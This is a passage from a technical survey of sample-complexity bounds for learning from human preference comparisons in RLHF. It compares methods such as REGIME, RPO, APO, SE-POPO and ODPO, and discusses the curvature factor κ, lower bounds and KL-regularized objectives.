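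With ten features and ε = 0.1, the count for RPO is then 3.0 × 10^8, about nine times the published count for REGIME. RPO needed fewer comparisons in the earlier table, which used κ = 57 for both methods. RPO could also use the smaller κ if its estimate excluded weights that predict impossible rewards, as REGIME's does. Pacchiano and colleagues define κ over gaps of up to 4 in this example, although their assumptions allow gaps of up to 8.

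The dimension d causes a similar problem. REGIME estimates Hd weights, while RPO uses the same d weights at every step. If the weights are the same at every step, REGIME in its published form needs κ²H²d²/ε² comparisons, and the crossover moves from κ = d to κ = d/H². With ten steps, its count in the second case rises from 9.0 × 10^7 to 9.0 × 10^9, above RPO's 9.5 × 10^8. A developer can avoid this increase by summing the features over all steps before running REGIME. If the weights differ between steps, RPO must also estimate Hd weights, and the crossover is at κ = Hd.

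### Worst prompts and hidden factors

The count for APO limits the loss on the worst prompt, and getting the same assurance from an average guarantee takes far more comparisons. If users send 10,000 prompts equally often, an average loss of 0.1 could mean a loss of 1,000 on a single prompt, if rewards can be that large. To ensure a loss of at most 0.1 on every prompt, a developer who relies only on an average guarantee has to bring the average down to 0.00001, which takes 10^8 times as many comparisons as an average of 0.1.

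The omitted factors can also change the order. In the first case, with answer features of length at most 1, B is 2, so the factor B³ raises APO's count from 5.7 × 10^5 to 4.6 × 10^6, close to RPO's 5.7 × 10^6. RPO's bound contains the cube of log(dT/δ), and keeping this factor and solving for T with δ = 0.05 raises its count to about 1.7 × 10^11. A fair comparison would need the logarithms and constants of every method, and the proofs are not designed to keep these small.

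### Upper bounds and actual performance

All these counts are upper bounds, so the methods may rank differently in practice than in the table. For example, the sharper analysis of REGIME divides the κ-dependent part of its bound by κ without changing its queries. In the Cartpole experiments, the variants of RPO found good policies with at most 150 comparisons, whereas for ε = 0.1 the formula κd³/ε² gives 400 even with a single feature and the smallest possible κ of 4.

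P2R can use fewer comparisons than its bound because it collects them only for trajectories that fail its test. If the RL algorithm's trajectories differ in only three of the ten features, about three trajectories need human labels, up to a logarithmic factor. In the first case, each label takes about κ²d²/ε² = 3.2 × 10^7 comparisons, so the total is roughly 10^8 instead of 3.2 × 10^8.

None of the experiments described earlier compares P2R, REGIME and RPO with one another, so they do not settle the order either.

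## Whether the curvature factor can be avoided

Every sample size in the comparison table for a guarantee on rewards contains κ. Das and colleagues believe their own factor of √κ is tight because their guarantee concerns real-valued rewards and not probabilities, but they give no proof.

Whether the curvature factor κ can be avoided appears to depend on randomness in the environment. If a person can compare the best option directly with its closest rivals, κ affects only a term in the sample size that stays fixed as ε shrinks. If policies lead to random outcomes, a factor close to κ can be unavoidable. Where this section names no paper, the supporting arguments are direct calculations, not published theorems.

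### Why logistic bandits lose κ

In each round of a logistic bandit, the learner picks an option with features a, which succeeds with probability σ(⟨θ\*, a⟩). For example, the learner might choose an advertisement and observe whether the user clicks. The loss in a round is the best option's success probability minus that of the chosen option.

The best regret bounds for this problem contain κ only in a lower-order term, according to Das and colleagues, who cite Abeille and colleagues (2021) among others. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) credits Faury and colleagues (2020) with removing the dependence on κ.

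A single option shows why this is possible. After n trials, the standard error of x = ⟨θ\*, a⟩ is 1/√(nσ′(x)). A small error in x changes the success probability by σ′(x) times as much, so the standard error of the probability is

σ′(x) · 1/√(nσ′(x)) = √(σ′(x)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n).

For x = 8 and n = 10,000, the learner can estimate x only to within about 0.55, but it can estimate the probability to within 0.0002. The small slope makes x hard to estimate, but it also means that an error in x changes the probability very little.

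The same cancellation works for d weights. To first order, the error in the success probability in round t is at most about √d·σ′_t·‖a_t‖_{H⁻¹}, where σ′_t is the slope of the link function at the chosen option. The round adds σ′_t·a_t a_tᵀ to H, so the elliptical potential bound applies to the vectors √σ′_t·a_t, and the errors sum to order d√T without κ. The factor κ remains in the corrections for the difference in slope between the estimated and true weights, but these corrections grow more slowly than √T.

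If the loss is a difference in rewards, the cancellation disappears, and measuring the largest gap to within ε again takes about κ/ε² answers.

The learner's goal also differs. Das and colleagues note that their problem does not reduce to a logistic bandit, because a person can compare only answers to the same prompt. Even with a single prompt, a logistic bandit algorithm that treated every ordered pair of answers as an option would search for the most one-sided comparison, the pair with the highest probability of a "yes". A preference learner instead needs an answer that no other answer beats.

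### A mistake that costs ε is a near-tie

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 8 and 8.1. Choosing B instead of C lowers the reward by 0.1, so a learner has to find out which of the two is better to bring its loss below 0.1.

If the learner compares B and C only with A, the person picks A about 335 times in a million against B and 303 times in a million against C. The learner has to detect the difference between these rates. If it compares B with C directly, the person prefers C 52.5% of the time, and 1/σ′ is about 4.

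The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the standard error of the gap between B and C to 0.1, assuming each answer has its own feature.

| How the learner chooses pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| B and C each compared with A | 1,256,000 |
| APO's rule, largest uncertainty measured with H | 419,000 |
| Largest uncertainty measured with V | 1,200 |
| B compared with C only | 400 |

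The first and last rows differ by a factor of about κ = 2,983. The first row applies to P2R because P2R compares every trajectory with the same reference τ₀.

The second row shows that the κ in APO's bound comes at least partly from how APO chooses comparisons, not only from a weakness of the proof. Comparing B or C with A barely reduces the uncertainty measured with H, so those pairs remain uncertain and APO keeps choosing them. Only about one comparison in 1,600 is between B and C, the near-tie. The rule based on V treats the three pairs alike, so a third of its comparisons are on the near-tie. It can fail in other problems, though, because it ignores a near-tie with a short feature difference if longer differences cover the same direction.

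For a single prompt with K answers, a simple tournament avoids κ entirely. The learner keeps a current champion and compares each other answer with it m times. A challenger becomes champion only if its share of wins exceeds ½ by more than half of σ(ε) − ½, or about ε/8. By Hoeffding's inequality, m = 32 log(K/δ)/ε² comparisons per challenger are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no worse answer replaces the champion and that any answer better than the champion by ε or more does. The final champion is therefore ε-optimal.

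A large gap makes the tournament easier, because the learner needs only the sign of the gap, which the person rarely gets wrong. However, the number of comparisons grows with the number of answers, and with 10,000 prompts the learner would have to run 10,000 tournaments.

### Eliminating clearly worse answers

Features let the learner transfer what it learns from one prompt to another, and it can still keep κ out of the leading term. Suppose that the learner has a list of all prompts and answers, as APO does, and works in two phases:

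1. It selects pairs by their uncertainty in V until it knows the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt to within ½. It then discards every answer whose estimated reward is more than ½ below that of another answer to the same prompt.
2. It starts a new dataset, selects pairs in the same way among the remaining answers only, and outputs the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

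The best answer to each prompt survives the first phase, because no other answer has a higher true reward and the estimates are off by at most ½. Any two surviving answers to the same prompt differ by at most 1 in true reward, so 1/σ′ is at most 5.1 for every comparison in the second phase.

The estimate must respect this limit too, so the learner excludes all weights that predict a larger gap between two survivors. The remaining set of weights is convex, and the argument that gave REGIME the newer confidence radius applies to it. By the analysis of APO with V, the total is

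T = Õ(κd² + (d² + B²d)/ε²).

κ multiplies only the cost of the first phase, which does not depend on ε. With ten features, a largest gap of 8, B = 4 and ε = 0.01, the formula κd²/ε² gives about 3 billion comparisons. The two phases need about 2.9 million, with logarithms and universal constants set to one in both cases.

The first phase takes on the order of κd² comparisons, and APO needs about that many anyway before its bound of d√(κ/T) falls below 1. The factor √κ is therefore avoidable in the leading term for the one-step problem that Das and colleagues study, contrary to what they believed.

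### The kernel-based result

Kayal and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a more general class of rewards. Their setting has one set of actions, no prompts and a logistic link function. The reward is a function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is defined by a kernel that measures how similar two actions are. Such a space can have infinitely many features.

The MR-LPF algorithm works in rounds of increasing length. Within each round it repeatedly queries the most uncertain pair among the remaining actions, then discards every action that is unlikely to be the best. After the first round, the preference probability for any two remaining actions lies between ¼ and ¾, so 1/σ′ is at most 16/3. The regret after T comparisons is of order √(Γ(T)·T), up to logarithmic factors. Γ(T), the maximum information gain, measures the complexity of the kernel and is of order d log T for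 linear rewards.

Kayal and colleagues measure loss in preference probability, but converting this loss to reward does not introduce a factor of κ. They compare each action with the best one, and σ is concave for positive gaps, so a reward shortfall Δ is at most R/(σ(R) − ½) times the shortfall in probability, σ(Δ) − ½, where R is the largest reward gap. This upper bound on the ratio is about 16 when R = 8, and the ratio itself is only about 4 for a nearly optimal action.

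κ remains in the first round and in a condition on T. The theorem holds only for T above a threshold T₀, and solving the paper's condition shows that T₀ is at least about 64κ⁴ times Γ² and a squared logarithm. Eliminating bad actions takes on the order of κ² comparisons in their analysis, but the first round consists of only √T comparisons, so T has to be of order κ⁴. A longer first round would reduce the threshold. So would a confidence bound that uses the true variance of the answers.

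In one experiment, Kayal and colleagues simulated preferences among 275 restaurants from user ratings between 1 and 5. MR-LPF had lower average regret than an earlier algorithm, MaxMinLCB. Ratings can differ by up to 4, which makes κ about 57 and 64κ⁴ more than 600 million, so the theorem gives little information about runs of practical length.

### A bound that is polynomial in the reward range

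In the two-phase method and in MR-LPF, the part of the sample size that does not depend on ε still grows exponentially with the largest gap. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, whose sample size is polynomial in the reward range R_max. The paper also studies a one-step problem with prompts under the Bradley–Terry model, but it evaluates a policy by its average performance over prompts.

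SE-POPO divides training into about R_max intervals. In each interval, the policy being trained produces one answer and a fixed sampler produces the other. The goal is to find a policy that beats the sampler as often as the best policy would. The resulting policy then becomes the sampler for the next interval.

If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. A policy that beats the sampler nearly as often must then be better than it by a constant amount of reward. Making that policy the new sampler, and repeating this about R_max times, brings the sampler close to the best policy, after which the comparisons are informative.

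Lemma 4.1 makes the last step precise. Let y′ be the sampler's answer and y an answer that is at most 1 better than y′. The reward shortfall of y from the best answer is then at most 20R_max times its shortfall in the probability of beating y′. A sampler that is close to optimal therefore replaces κ by a factor of order R_max. The final sample size is

Õ(d·R_max⁷·log|R|/ε²),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

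For a reward range of 8, the seventh power is about 2.1 million, compared with κ = 2,983. It becomes smaller than κ only for ranges above about 21.

The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two answers. If rewards are linear in a few features, the logistic function of a reward gap is generally not linear in those features, so a linear model of the probabilities may need many more features. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of such logistic models grows with κ, which suggests that exponential growth could return through d. According to the paper, its results extend to a more general complexity measure, but the same question arises there.

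The paper's experiments fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model instead of human judges. SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts after three iterations, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative DPO.

A separate test, which bears more directly on κ, compared drawing both answers from the current policy with always drawing one from the original model. The third iteration beat the original model on 91.2% of prompts with the first method and 89.4% with the second. The text reports a much larger difference in average reward in favour of the first method, but the printed table shows the opposite for the third iteration. Two entries in the table appear to be swapped, since the value given for the second method, −0.02, matches the main experiment's result for the first.

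### A sure outcome against a lottery

In a Markov decision process, random transitions can prevent the learner from ever comparing two trajectories with nearly equal rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first always leads to a trajectory M, whose reward is either R + ε or R − ε. The second leads to a trajectory with reward 0 or one with reward 2R, each with probability ½. The learner knows everything except which of the two rewards M has.

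The lottery is worth R on average, so the wrong choice lowers the expected reward by only ε. But a person compares trajectories rather than policies. M differs from each of the lottery's two outcomes by about R, and comparing those outcomes with each other gives no information about M.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one answer helps to tell the two possibilities apart. For a comparison of M with either outcome, it is about

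½·(2ε)²·σ′(R) ≈ 2ε²e^(−R).

To choose correctly with probability at least 95% in both cases, the learner needs answers with a total divergence of at least 2.65, however it chooses its questions. This takes about 1.3·e^R/ε² comparisons. For R = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 7,500, while 530 would be enough if the person could compare two options that differ by ε.

The largest gap in this environment is 2R, so κ is about e^(2R) and the number of comparisons is of order √κ/ε². Unequal odds bring it closer to κ. Let the lottery pay a jackpot of about G with probability 2/G and 0 otherwise, and let the sure outcome be worth 2. The learner knows every reward except the jackpot's. It gets the most information about the jackpot by comparing it with the sure outcome, at a gap of about G − 2. An error of u in the jackpot's reward changes the value of the lottery by only 2u/G, so a standard error of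 ε in that value takes about

(2/G)²·e^(G − 2)/ε² ≈ 0.54·κ/(G²ε²)

comparisons. For G = 16 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1.9 million, compared with 300,000 for the even lottery with the same range.

For general Markov decision processes, the dependence on κ in bounds such as κd²/ε² is therefore necessary up to a factor of G², where G is the reward range. Das and colleagues' belief fits this setting better than their own, where a person compares the answers a policy chooses between.

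The lottery also limits how far SE-POPO can be extended. The SE-POPO paper leaves multi-turn conversations to future work. When a language model writes a single answer, each word it adds changes the text deterministically, so a person can compare complete answers directly. In a conversation, the user's replies can be random, so choosing between two model replies can mean choosing between a sure outcome and a lottery. A bound that is polynomial in the reward range cannot hold for all such problems without further assumptions.

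### When other trajectories help

The exponential factor arises because the environment contains no trajectories with intermediate rewards. Suppose R = 8 in the even lottery and the agent can also produce trajectories worth about 2, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 14. The learner can then compare neighbouring trajectories and add up the gaps, each close to 2.

Estimating the difference between the two policies with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 298,000 comparisons without the intermediate trajectories but about 15,000 with them, even though the learner also has to estimate the additional gaps. For a general R, using intermediate trajectories spaced 2 apart in reward takes about 2.4R²/ε² comparisons instead of e^R/ε². The learner gets this reduction only if it deliberately compares neighbouring trajectories, whereas P2R would compare all of them with τ₀.

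Asking people a different question can also remove the problem. If they judged the expected outcome of an action, as Zhan and colleagues assume for action-based comparisons, they could compare the sure outcome with the lottery itself.

### Two impossibility results by Wang et al.

Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues covers the extreme case of the lottery, in which the person always prefers the better trajectory. Their example has three final states, and the person always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. One action leads to the first or third state with equal probability, and the other always leads to the second.

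Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 are consistent with all the answers, as are rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The lottery is worth −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the best action differs. No number of comparisons can identify the best action, because the answers depend only on the order of the three states. With a logistic link and a finite reward range, the learner can eventually succeed, but the number of comparisons it needs grows without limit as the range grows.

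Lemma 2 covers the case where the learner does not know the link function. Wang and colleagues give two link functions and two sets of rewards that produce the same preference probabilities (0.7, 0.8 and 0.903) for the three pairs of states. One link is logistic, with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and the other is piecewise linear, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The ratio of the first reward gap (between the first and second states) to the second (between the second and third) differs between the two sets, so some lottery over the first and third states is better than the second state under one set and worse under the other.

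The probabilities in the published proof do not show this. With a 39% chance of the first state and a 61% chance of the third, the lottery is the worse action under both sets of rewards. Swapping the two probabilities fixes the example. The lottery is then worth about −0.02 with the logistic link and 0.005 with the other link, while the second state is worth 0 with both.

Both lemmas depend on random outcomes. If every action led to a single known trajectory, the learner could choose the best one from the order of the trajectories alone, without knowing the exact link function or the size of any large gap.

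### More than two options

In the lottery, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with R when people rank several options instead of comparing two. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of M and both outcomes of the even lottery provides about 2e^(−R) of Fisher information about the reward of M, only twice as much as a single comparison.

Rankings can help more in one-step problems. A person who ranks the answers A, B and C from the earlier example always reveals which of B and C they prefer, so every ranking includes the informative comparison between the two nearly tied answers. Published bounds do not always show this benefit. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study online learning with more than two options and point out that earlier guarantees do not improve with longer rankings and can get worse. For example,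 the bound for Dope has a factor of K⁶ for rankings of K answers.

In *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback*, Lee and Oh (2025) study a learner that repeatedly offers a user a set of items, as a recommender system does. The user's choice follows a multinomial logistic model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options. For linear Markov decision processes, they prove a lower bound on regret and show that their algorithm nearly matches it. The bound applies to learning from these choices, not from comparisons of complete trajectories.

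*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) examines how the difficulty of recovering a ranking depends on whether people rank all items or name only the winner. It converts utilities into probabilities, as κ does in the bounds above, but uses a separate "resolution factor" for each type of feedback. These factors require log-concave noise, which includes the noise in the Bradley–Terry model. The paper leaves open the cases in between, such as when people rank only their top few items.

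## What lower bounds say about dimension and sample size

The lottery argument used two possible rewards that are hard to distinguish with few comparisons. The same argument shows how the number of comparisons must grow with the dimension d and the accuracy ε. The result is a lower bound, a number of comparisons below which every learner fails on at least one problem. In the constructions below, reward gaps are small and κ is close to its minimum of 4. Where no paper is named, the arguments are again direct calculations.

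### Two rewards that look alike

Suppose a prompt has two answers and the reward gap between them is either ε or −ε. A learner that picks the wrong answer loses ε. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of a person's choices at gaps x and y is at most (x − y)²/8. For gaps of ε and −ε this bound is ε²/2, so the total divergence over T comparisons is at most Tε²/2.

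The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this into a statement about mistakes. Whatever rule the learner uses, its error probabilities in the two cases add up to at least ½e^(−Tε²/2). If both are to be at most δ, then

T ≥ (2/ε²)·log(1/(4δ)).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 320 comparisons, or 530 with the sharper inequality used for the lottery. Since the bound grows as 1/ε², no method can improve on that rate for all problems.

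Lower bounds for numerical rewards carry over to comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, people answer as if they scored each trajectory as its reward plus Gumbel noise and chose the one with the higher score. A learner that saw both scores could work out the answer itself, so if T noisy scores are too few to solve a problem, T/2 comparisons are too few as well.

### One factor of d or two

Suppose there are d prompts, each with two answers and its own feature, so the dimension is d. The reward gap between the two answers is either ε or −ε for every prompt. Comparisons for one prompt give no information about the others, so the learner needs about 1/ε² comparisons per prompt and d/ε² in total.

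A single prompt with many answers can be harder. Suppose an answer consists of d choices between +1 and −1, each divided by √d so that the feature vector has length 1, and each weight is either ε/√d or −ε/√d. Each wrong choice lowers the reward by 2ε/d, so a learner that gets half of them wrong loses ε.

Flipping the sign of weight i changes the gap of a comparison with feature difference z by 2ε|z_i|/√d, which produces a divergence of at most ε²z_i²/(2d). Since ‖z‖ is at most 2, the divergences for all d signs sum to at most 2ε²/d per comparison. The learner needs a constant divergence for most of the signs, or a total of order d, and therefore needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons.

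The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. An environment with d steps and two actions per step has one trajectory for each sequence of actions, so general bounds for REGIME and RPO cannot grow more slowly than d²/ε². Choosing prompts actively does not help in the worst case either because, as *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) points out, a problem may contain only one prompt.

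Lower bounds on regret depend on the number of possible answers, or actions. *Squeeze All* (2022), a paper on bandits with numerical rewards, lists bounds of order √(dT) for finitely many actions and d√T for infinitely many. It also cites a bound of √(dT·log T·log N) for N actions, where N ≤ 2^(d/2). Ignoring the log T factor, this corresponds to d·log(N)/ε² samples, which reaches order d²/ε² once log N is of order d.

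An upper bound with the same form follows if the learner fixes its comparisons in advance with an optimal design. The confidence ellipsoid covers all directions at once, which widens the error bound by a factor of √d. For a single pair of answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(κd/T) when T is large. A bound that covers only M pairs therefore needs about κd·log(M)/ε² comparisons instead of κd²/ε².

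For the earlier pool of 60,000 pairs, log M is 11. The learner gains nothing with ten features, but with the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, the count falls by a factor of about 70. The d² in the guarantee for APO is therefore not always necessary.

### Regret bounds for contextual preference bandits

Both rates appear in the literature on contextual preference bandits. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020), which Aadirupa Saha co-wrote, claims regret of order √(dT) and a matching lower bound, even for infinitely large decision spaces. That rate cannot hold if the learner may choose any vector in the unit ball, because regret of order d√T is then unavoidable. The claim makes sense if each round offers only a limited number of candidates from the larger space.

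According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Saha's (2021) MaxInP algorithm keeps a set of plausible winners, compares the most informative pair among them, and has regret of order κd√T. The same paper attributes a lower bound of order d√T for linear rewards to Li and colleagues (2024).

The paper's own algorithm, GINOP, matches that lower bound in its leading term. It chooses both answers together, by maximizing the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about the gap between them. Its regret for linear rewards is of order

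d√T + κd³.

For the average loss per round to fall below ε, this guarantee requires about d²/ε² + κd³/ε comparisons. The second term is larger when ε is above 1/(κd), which is 0.0018 with ten features and a largest gap of 4, so that term determines the guarantee at ordinary accuracies. In a simulation with ten features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP and two other algorithms.

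### A lower bound for the final policy

A final policy can be good even if regret is high, so these lower bounds on regret do not limit its quality. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for the final policy. It uses the same one-step problem and worst-prompt criterion as Das and colleagues, but the learner has to choose all T pairs before anyone answers.

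Their method, ODPO, computes an approximately optimal design over all available pairs with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight to the most uncertain pair. People then label the selected pairs, and the learner fits the weights once. If features and weights have length at most 1, the expected suboptimality is at most about

30·(d + 2)·√(log T)/√T.

The lower bound states that for d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least

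d·e^(−5)/(4√T)

on some problem. Both bounds contain d/√T, which corresponds to d²/ε² comparisons.

But the constants differ greatly: even without the logarithm, the upper bound is about 18,000 times the lower one, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million in the number of comparisons. At T = d² the lower bound is only 0.0017, so the theorem places no restriction on learners whose error is larger than that. The theorem settles the powers of d and T for large sets of answers, but developers can't use it to work out how many labels to buy.

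As in the bound for Dope, κ is missing only because gaps are at most 2. For larger rewards, the proof of the upper bound would give κ²d²/ε². In ODPO, the learner rounds up the number of questions for each pair, so if Frank–Wolfe starts from equal weights and leaves every weight positive, people must label every pair at least once. Starting from a small set of pairs avoids this.

Scheid and colleagues also show that if the learner cannot choose its prompts and they arrive in an arbitrary order, no guarantee for the worst prompt can improve with T. Suppose that the first T − 1 prompts all concern the first feature and the last prompt concerns the second. The learner then gets only one useful answer about the last prompt. With a gap of 2, the person gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, however large T is, and the learner then loses 2 on that prompt.

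### When the dataset is fixed

Many developers start from comparisons that someone else has collected. In that case the quality of the data limits the learner, and Zhu and colleagues measure it by a coverage number Λ. If Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the compared feature differences z, then Λ is an upper limit on the length of the best policy's expected features in the norm of Σ⁻¹. It is large if the data contain few comparisons similar to the best policy's answers. Their lower bound on suboptimality is of order

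Λ√(d/n)

for n comparisons, which means that the learner needs about Λ²d/ε² of them.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three answers each. For every prompt, the first answer is either better or worse than the second by Δ. The dataset never compares these two answers directly. It almost always compares the third answer with the second, and compares it with the first in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases.

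Only about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt give any information about the first answer. Its two possible rewards differ by 2Δ, so each of these comparisons adds at most Δ²/2 to the divergence between the two cases. The learner therefore cannot reliably find the better answer unless Δ is at least of order Λ√(d/n).

A learner that could choose its own questions would compare the first two answers directly and need only about d/ε² comparisons. The extra factor of Λ² therefore comes from relying on a poorly chosen dataset. With an optimal design over the relevant differences, Λ² is at most d, and the formula becomes d²/ε².

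To match this bound, the learner has to avoid policies that the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues use a pessimistic rule, which judges each policy by its lowest value over all weights in the confidence set. They also give an example with four actions in which maximizing the estimated reward fails. The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of the first two actions and a single comparison of the second with the third. With probability 27%, the person prefers the worse action in that single comparison, and the estimate can then favour one of the two worst actions. The expected loss from maximizing the estimated reward stays above 0.1 however large n is, while the pessimistic rule's expected loss shrinks like 1/√n.

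### The upper bounds against the lower bounds

The table omits constants and logarithms of T and 1/δ. M is the number of pairs the learner can compare.

| Problem | Comparisons needed in the worst case | Upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Few candidates, log M below d | d/ε² | κd·log(M)/ε² with a fixed optimal design |
| Large sets of answers or policies | d²/ε² | κd²/ε² for REGIME and for APO with V; κd³/ε² for RPO and for P2R with OMLE |
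| Fixed dataset with coverage Λ | Λ²d/ε² | κ²Λ²d/ε² for the pessimistic rule |

The entries for REGIME, APO and P2R use the sharper analyses derived earlier. For large sets, the bounds for REGIME and APO match the lower bound in d and ε and differ from it only in κ. The two-phase method for one-step problems also removes κ from the leading term, which then matches the lower bound when B² ≤ d. The bounds for RPO and P2R with OMLE have one more factor of d than the lower bound.

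### The extra factor of random exploration

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the d^(3/2) dependence in their regret bound matches the best previous results for random exploration in reinforcement learning. The standard proofs, including theirs, widen the random draws by a factor of about √d so that the learner is optimistic often enough.

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, show that this widening is sometimes unnecessary. They prove regret of order d√T·log T for ordinary Thompson sampling in linear bandits with numerical rewards. Their result assumes that the set of actions contains a neighbourhood of the origin and has a smooth, evenly curved boundary, like a ball.

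A rough calculation for the unit ball shows why this works. The best action for weights θ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of θ, so a random change in θ always tilts the action. Let θ\* have length 1 and let 1/v be the variance of the draw in each direction perpendicular to it. The tilt then has an average squared length of 1/v per direction, and playing the action adds about 1/v to v, so v is about √(2t) after t rounds. The loss from a tilt is half its squared length, or about d/(2v) over all directions, and the losses over T rounds sum to about d√(T/2).

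If the draws have d times this variance, the learner gains information faster, but each tilt adds more regret. The same calculation then gives a regret of d^(3/2)·√(T/2), so on the ball, widening the draws increases the regret by a factor of √d. The calculation ignores the error in the estimate itself, which the published proof accounts for.

The argument relies on the curved boundary. In a tabular environment, where the policies' expected features form a polytope, a small change in the weights usually leaves the best policy at the same corner, so the learner may gain no new information from a narrow draw. Abeille and colleagues cite examples by Hamidi and Bayati (2023) and Zhang (2022) in which Thompson sampling without widening has regret proportional to T, because the learner keeps choosing a "trap" action that yields less reward and provides no information.

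Their bound also worsens as the action set approaches a polytope, because it contains M/m, the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. For an ℓ_q ball with q ≥ 2, a shape between a sphere and a cube, this ratio is q − 1, which is 1 for the sphere and 100 for the near-cube with q = 101. The setting also differs from RPO's in that the learner plays an exact feature vector and observes a numerical reward, while RPO receives one answer about two random trajectories.

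Widening the draws does not cause the problem in RPO's pure-exploration variant, because its draws are centred at zero and multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change the best policy. If the policies' features fill a unit ball, the draws explore all directions equally and V grows to about (2T/d)·I. The uncertainty about any feature difference is then at most √(2d/T), which gives a suboptimality of order d√(κ/T), without the third factor of d in the sample size. The same may not hold for every polytope, and none of these papers proves a lower bound of d³/ε² for the final policy of a randomised method.

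### How many questions low regret requires

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari et al., 2023) gives a lower bound for a learner that acts in every round but can choose whether to query a preference. An adversary may choose the contexts. The paper reports that its algorithm's regret and number of queries depend optimally, up to logarithmic factors, on the number of rounds T and the gap Δ between the best action and the others.

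By the two-reward argument, regret of order √T can require about T questions. Suppose the gap Δ between two actions is a small multiple of 1/√T. Finding its sign takes a number of questions proportional to T, and a learner that asks far fewer has to guess, which can add regret of as much as Δ in every round. If Δ stays fixed as T grows, about 1/Δ² questions are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

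Even with this result, a developer can learn one good policy without asking a question in every round. For a system that will serve a million users, regret of √T = 1,000 means an average loss of 0.001, which takes about a million comparisons by the 1/ε² rule. A developer who accepts a loss of 0.1 in a problem with two actions can stop after several hundred questions and deploy the policy to everyone. The regret may then reach 100,000, but the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of users.

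On the unit ball, average regret per round can also be much larger than the final policy's loss. Abeille and colleagues cite a theorem that regret of order d√T is unavoidable there. Suppose θ\* has length 1 and the learner spends T rounds exploring all directions equally, with numerical rewards and noise of variance 1. The squared error of its estimate is about d²/T, and the action it finally chooses loses about half of that. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, the final loss is about 0.005, while regret of d√T would mean an average loss of 0.1 per round.

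### Rates faster than 1/√T

The final loss on the ball falls as 1/T because θ\* has a fixed length. The lower bound of d/√T still holds in the worst case, because the length of θ\* can shrink as T grows. Other assumptions that rule out such hard cases also allow faster rates.

When the gap between answers is fixed, the expected loss falls exponentially with T once the learner has enough data to identify the best answer. For example, suppose one of two answers is better by 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of 500 comparisons favours the worse answer with a probability of at most 3 × 10^(−7), so the expected loss is below 2 × 10^(−7). Under the 1/ε² rule, this accuracy would require many trillions of comparisons.

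*Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021) shows that when a person chooses from K items at a time, finding the best item takes at least order d/Δ² choices, where d is the dimension and Δ is the smallest gap. The paper's upper bound is of order d²/(KΔ²), which matches the lower bound when K is comparable to d. Neither bound is useful for a language model with thousands of almost equally good answers, because Δ is close to zero.

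Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained language model π close to the original model π₀. The objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[r] − ρ·KL(π‖π₀),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective chooses each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(a)·e^(r(a)/ρ). A small error in the rewards changes these probabilities only slightly, whereas without the penalty it can make the learner switch to a different answer.

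If the learner's reward estimates are off by about u, its loss in J is about u²/(2ρ) when u is small compared with ρ. With a well-designed set of comparisons, u² is of order κd/T. The learner therefore needs about κd/(2ρε) comparisons to reduce its loss to ε, and making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many comparisons rather than a hundred.

This faster rate applies to suboptimality in J, which can be zero even when a policy loses reward. Suppose a prompt has two answers whose rewards differ by 2, π₀ chooses each with equal probability, and ρ is 1. The best policy for J still picks the worse answer 12% of the time, so its average reward is 0.24 below the maximum.

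To guarantee a small loss in reward, the developer has to weaken the penalty. If π₀ chooses uniformly among K answers, the penalty reduces reward by at most ρ·log K, so ρ has to be about ε/(2·log K) to keep this reduction below ε/2. Substituting this value into κd/(2ρε) gives a number of comparisons of order κd·log(K)/ε², which again scales as 1/ε².
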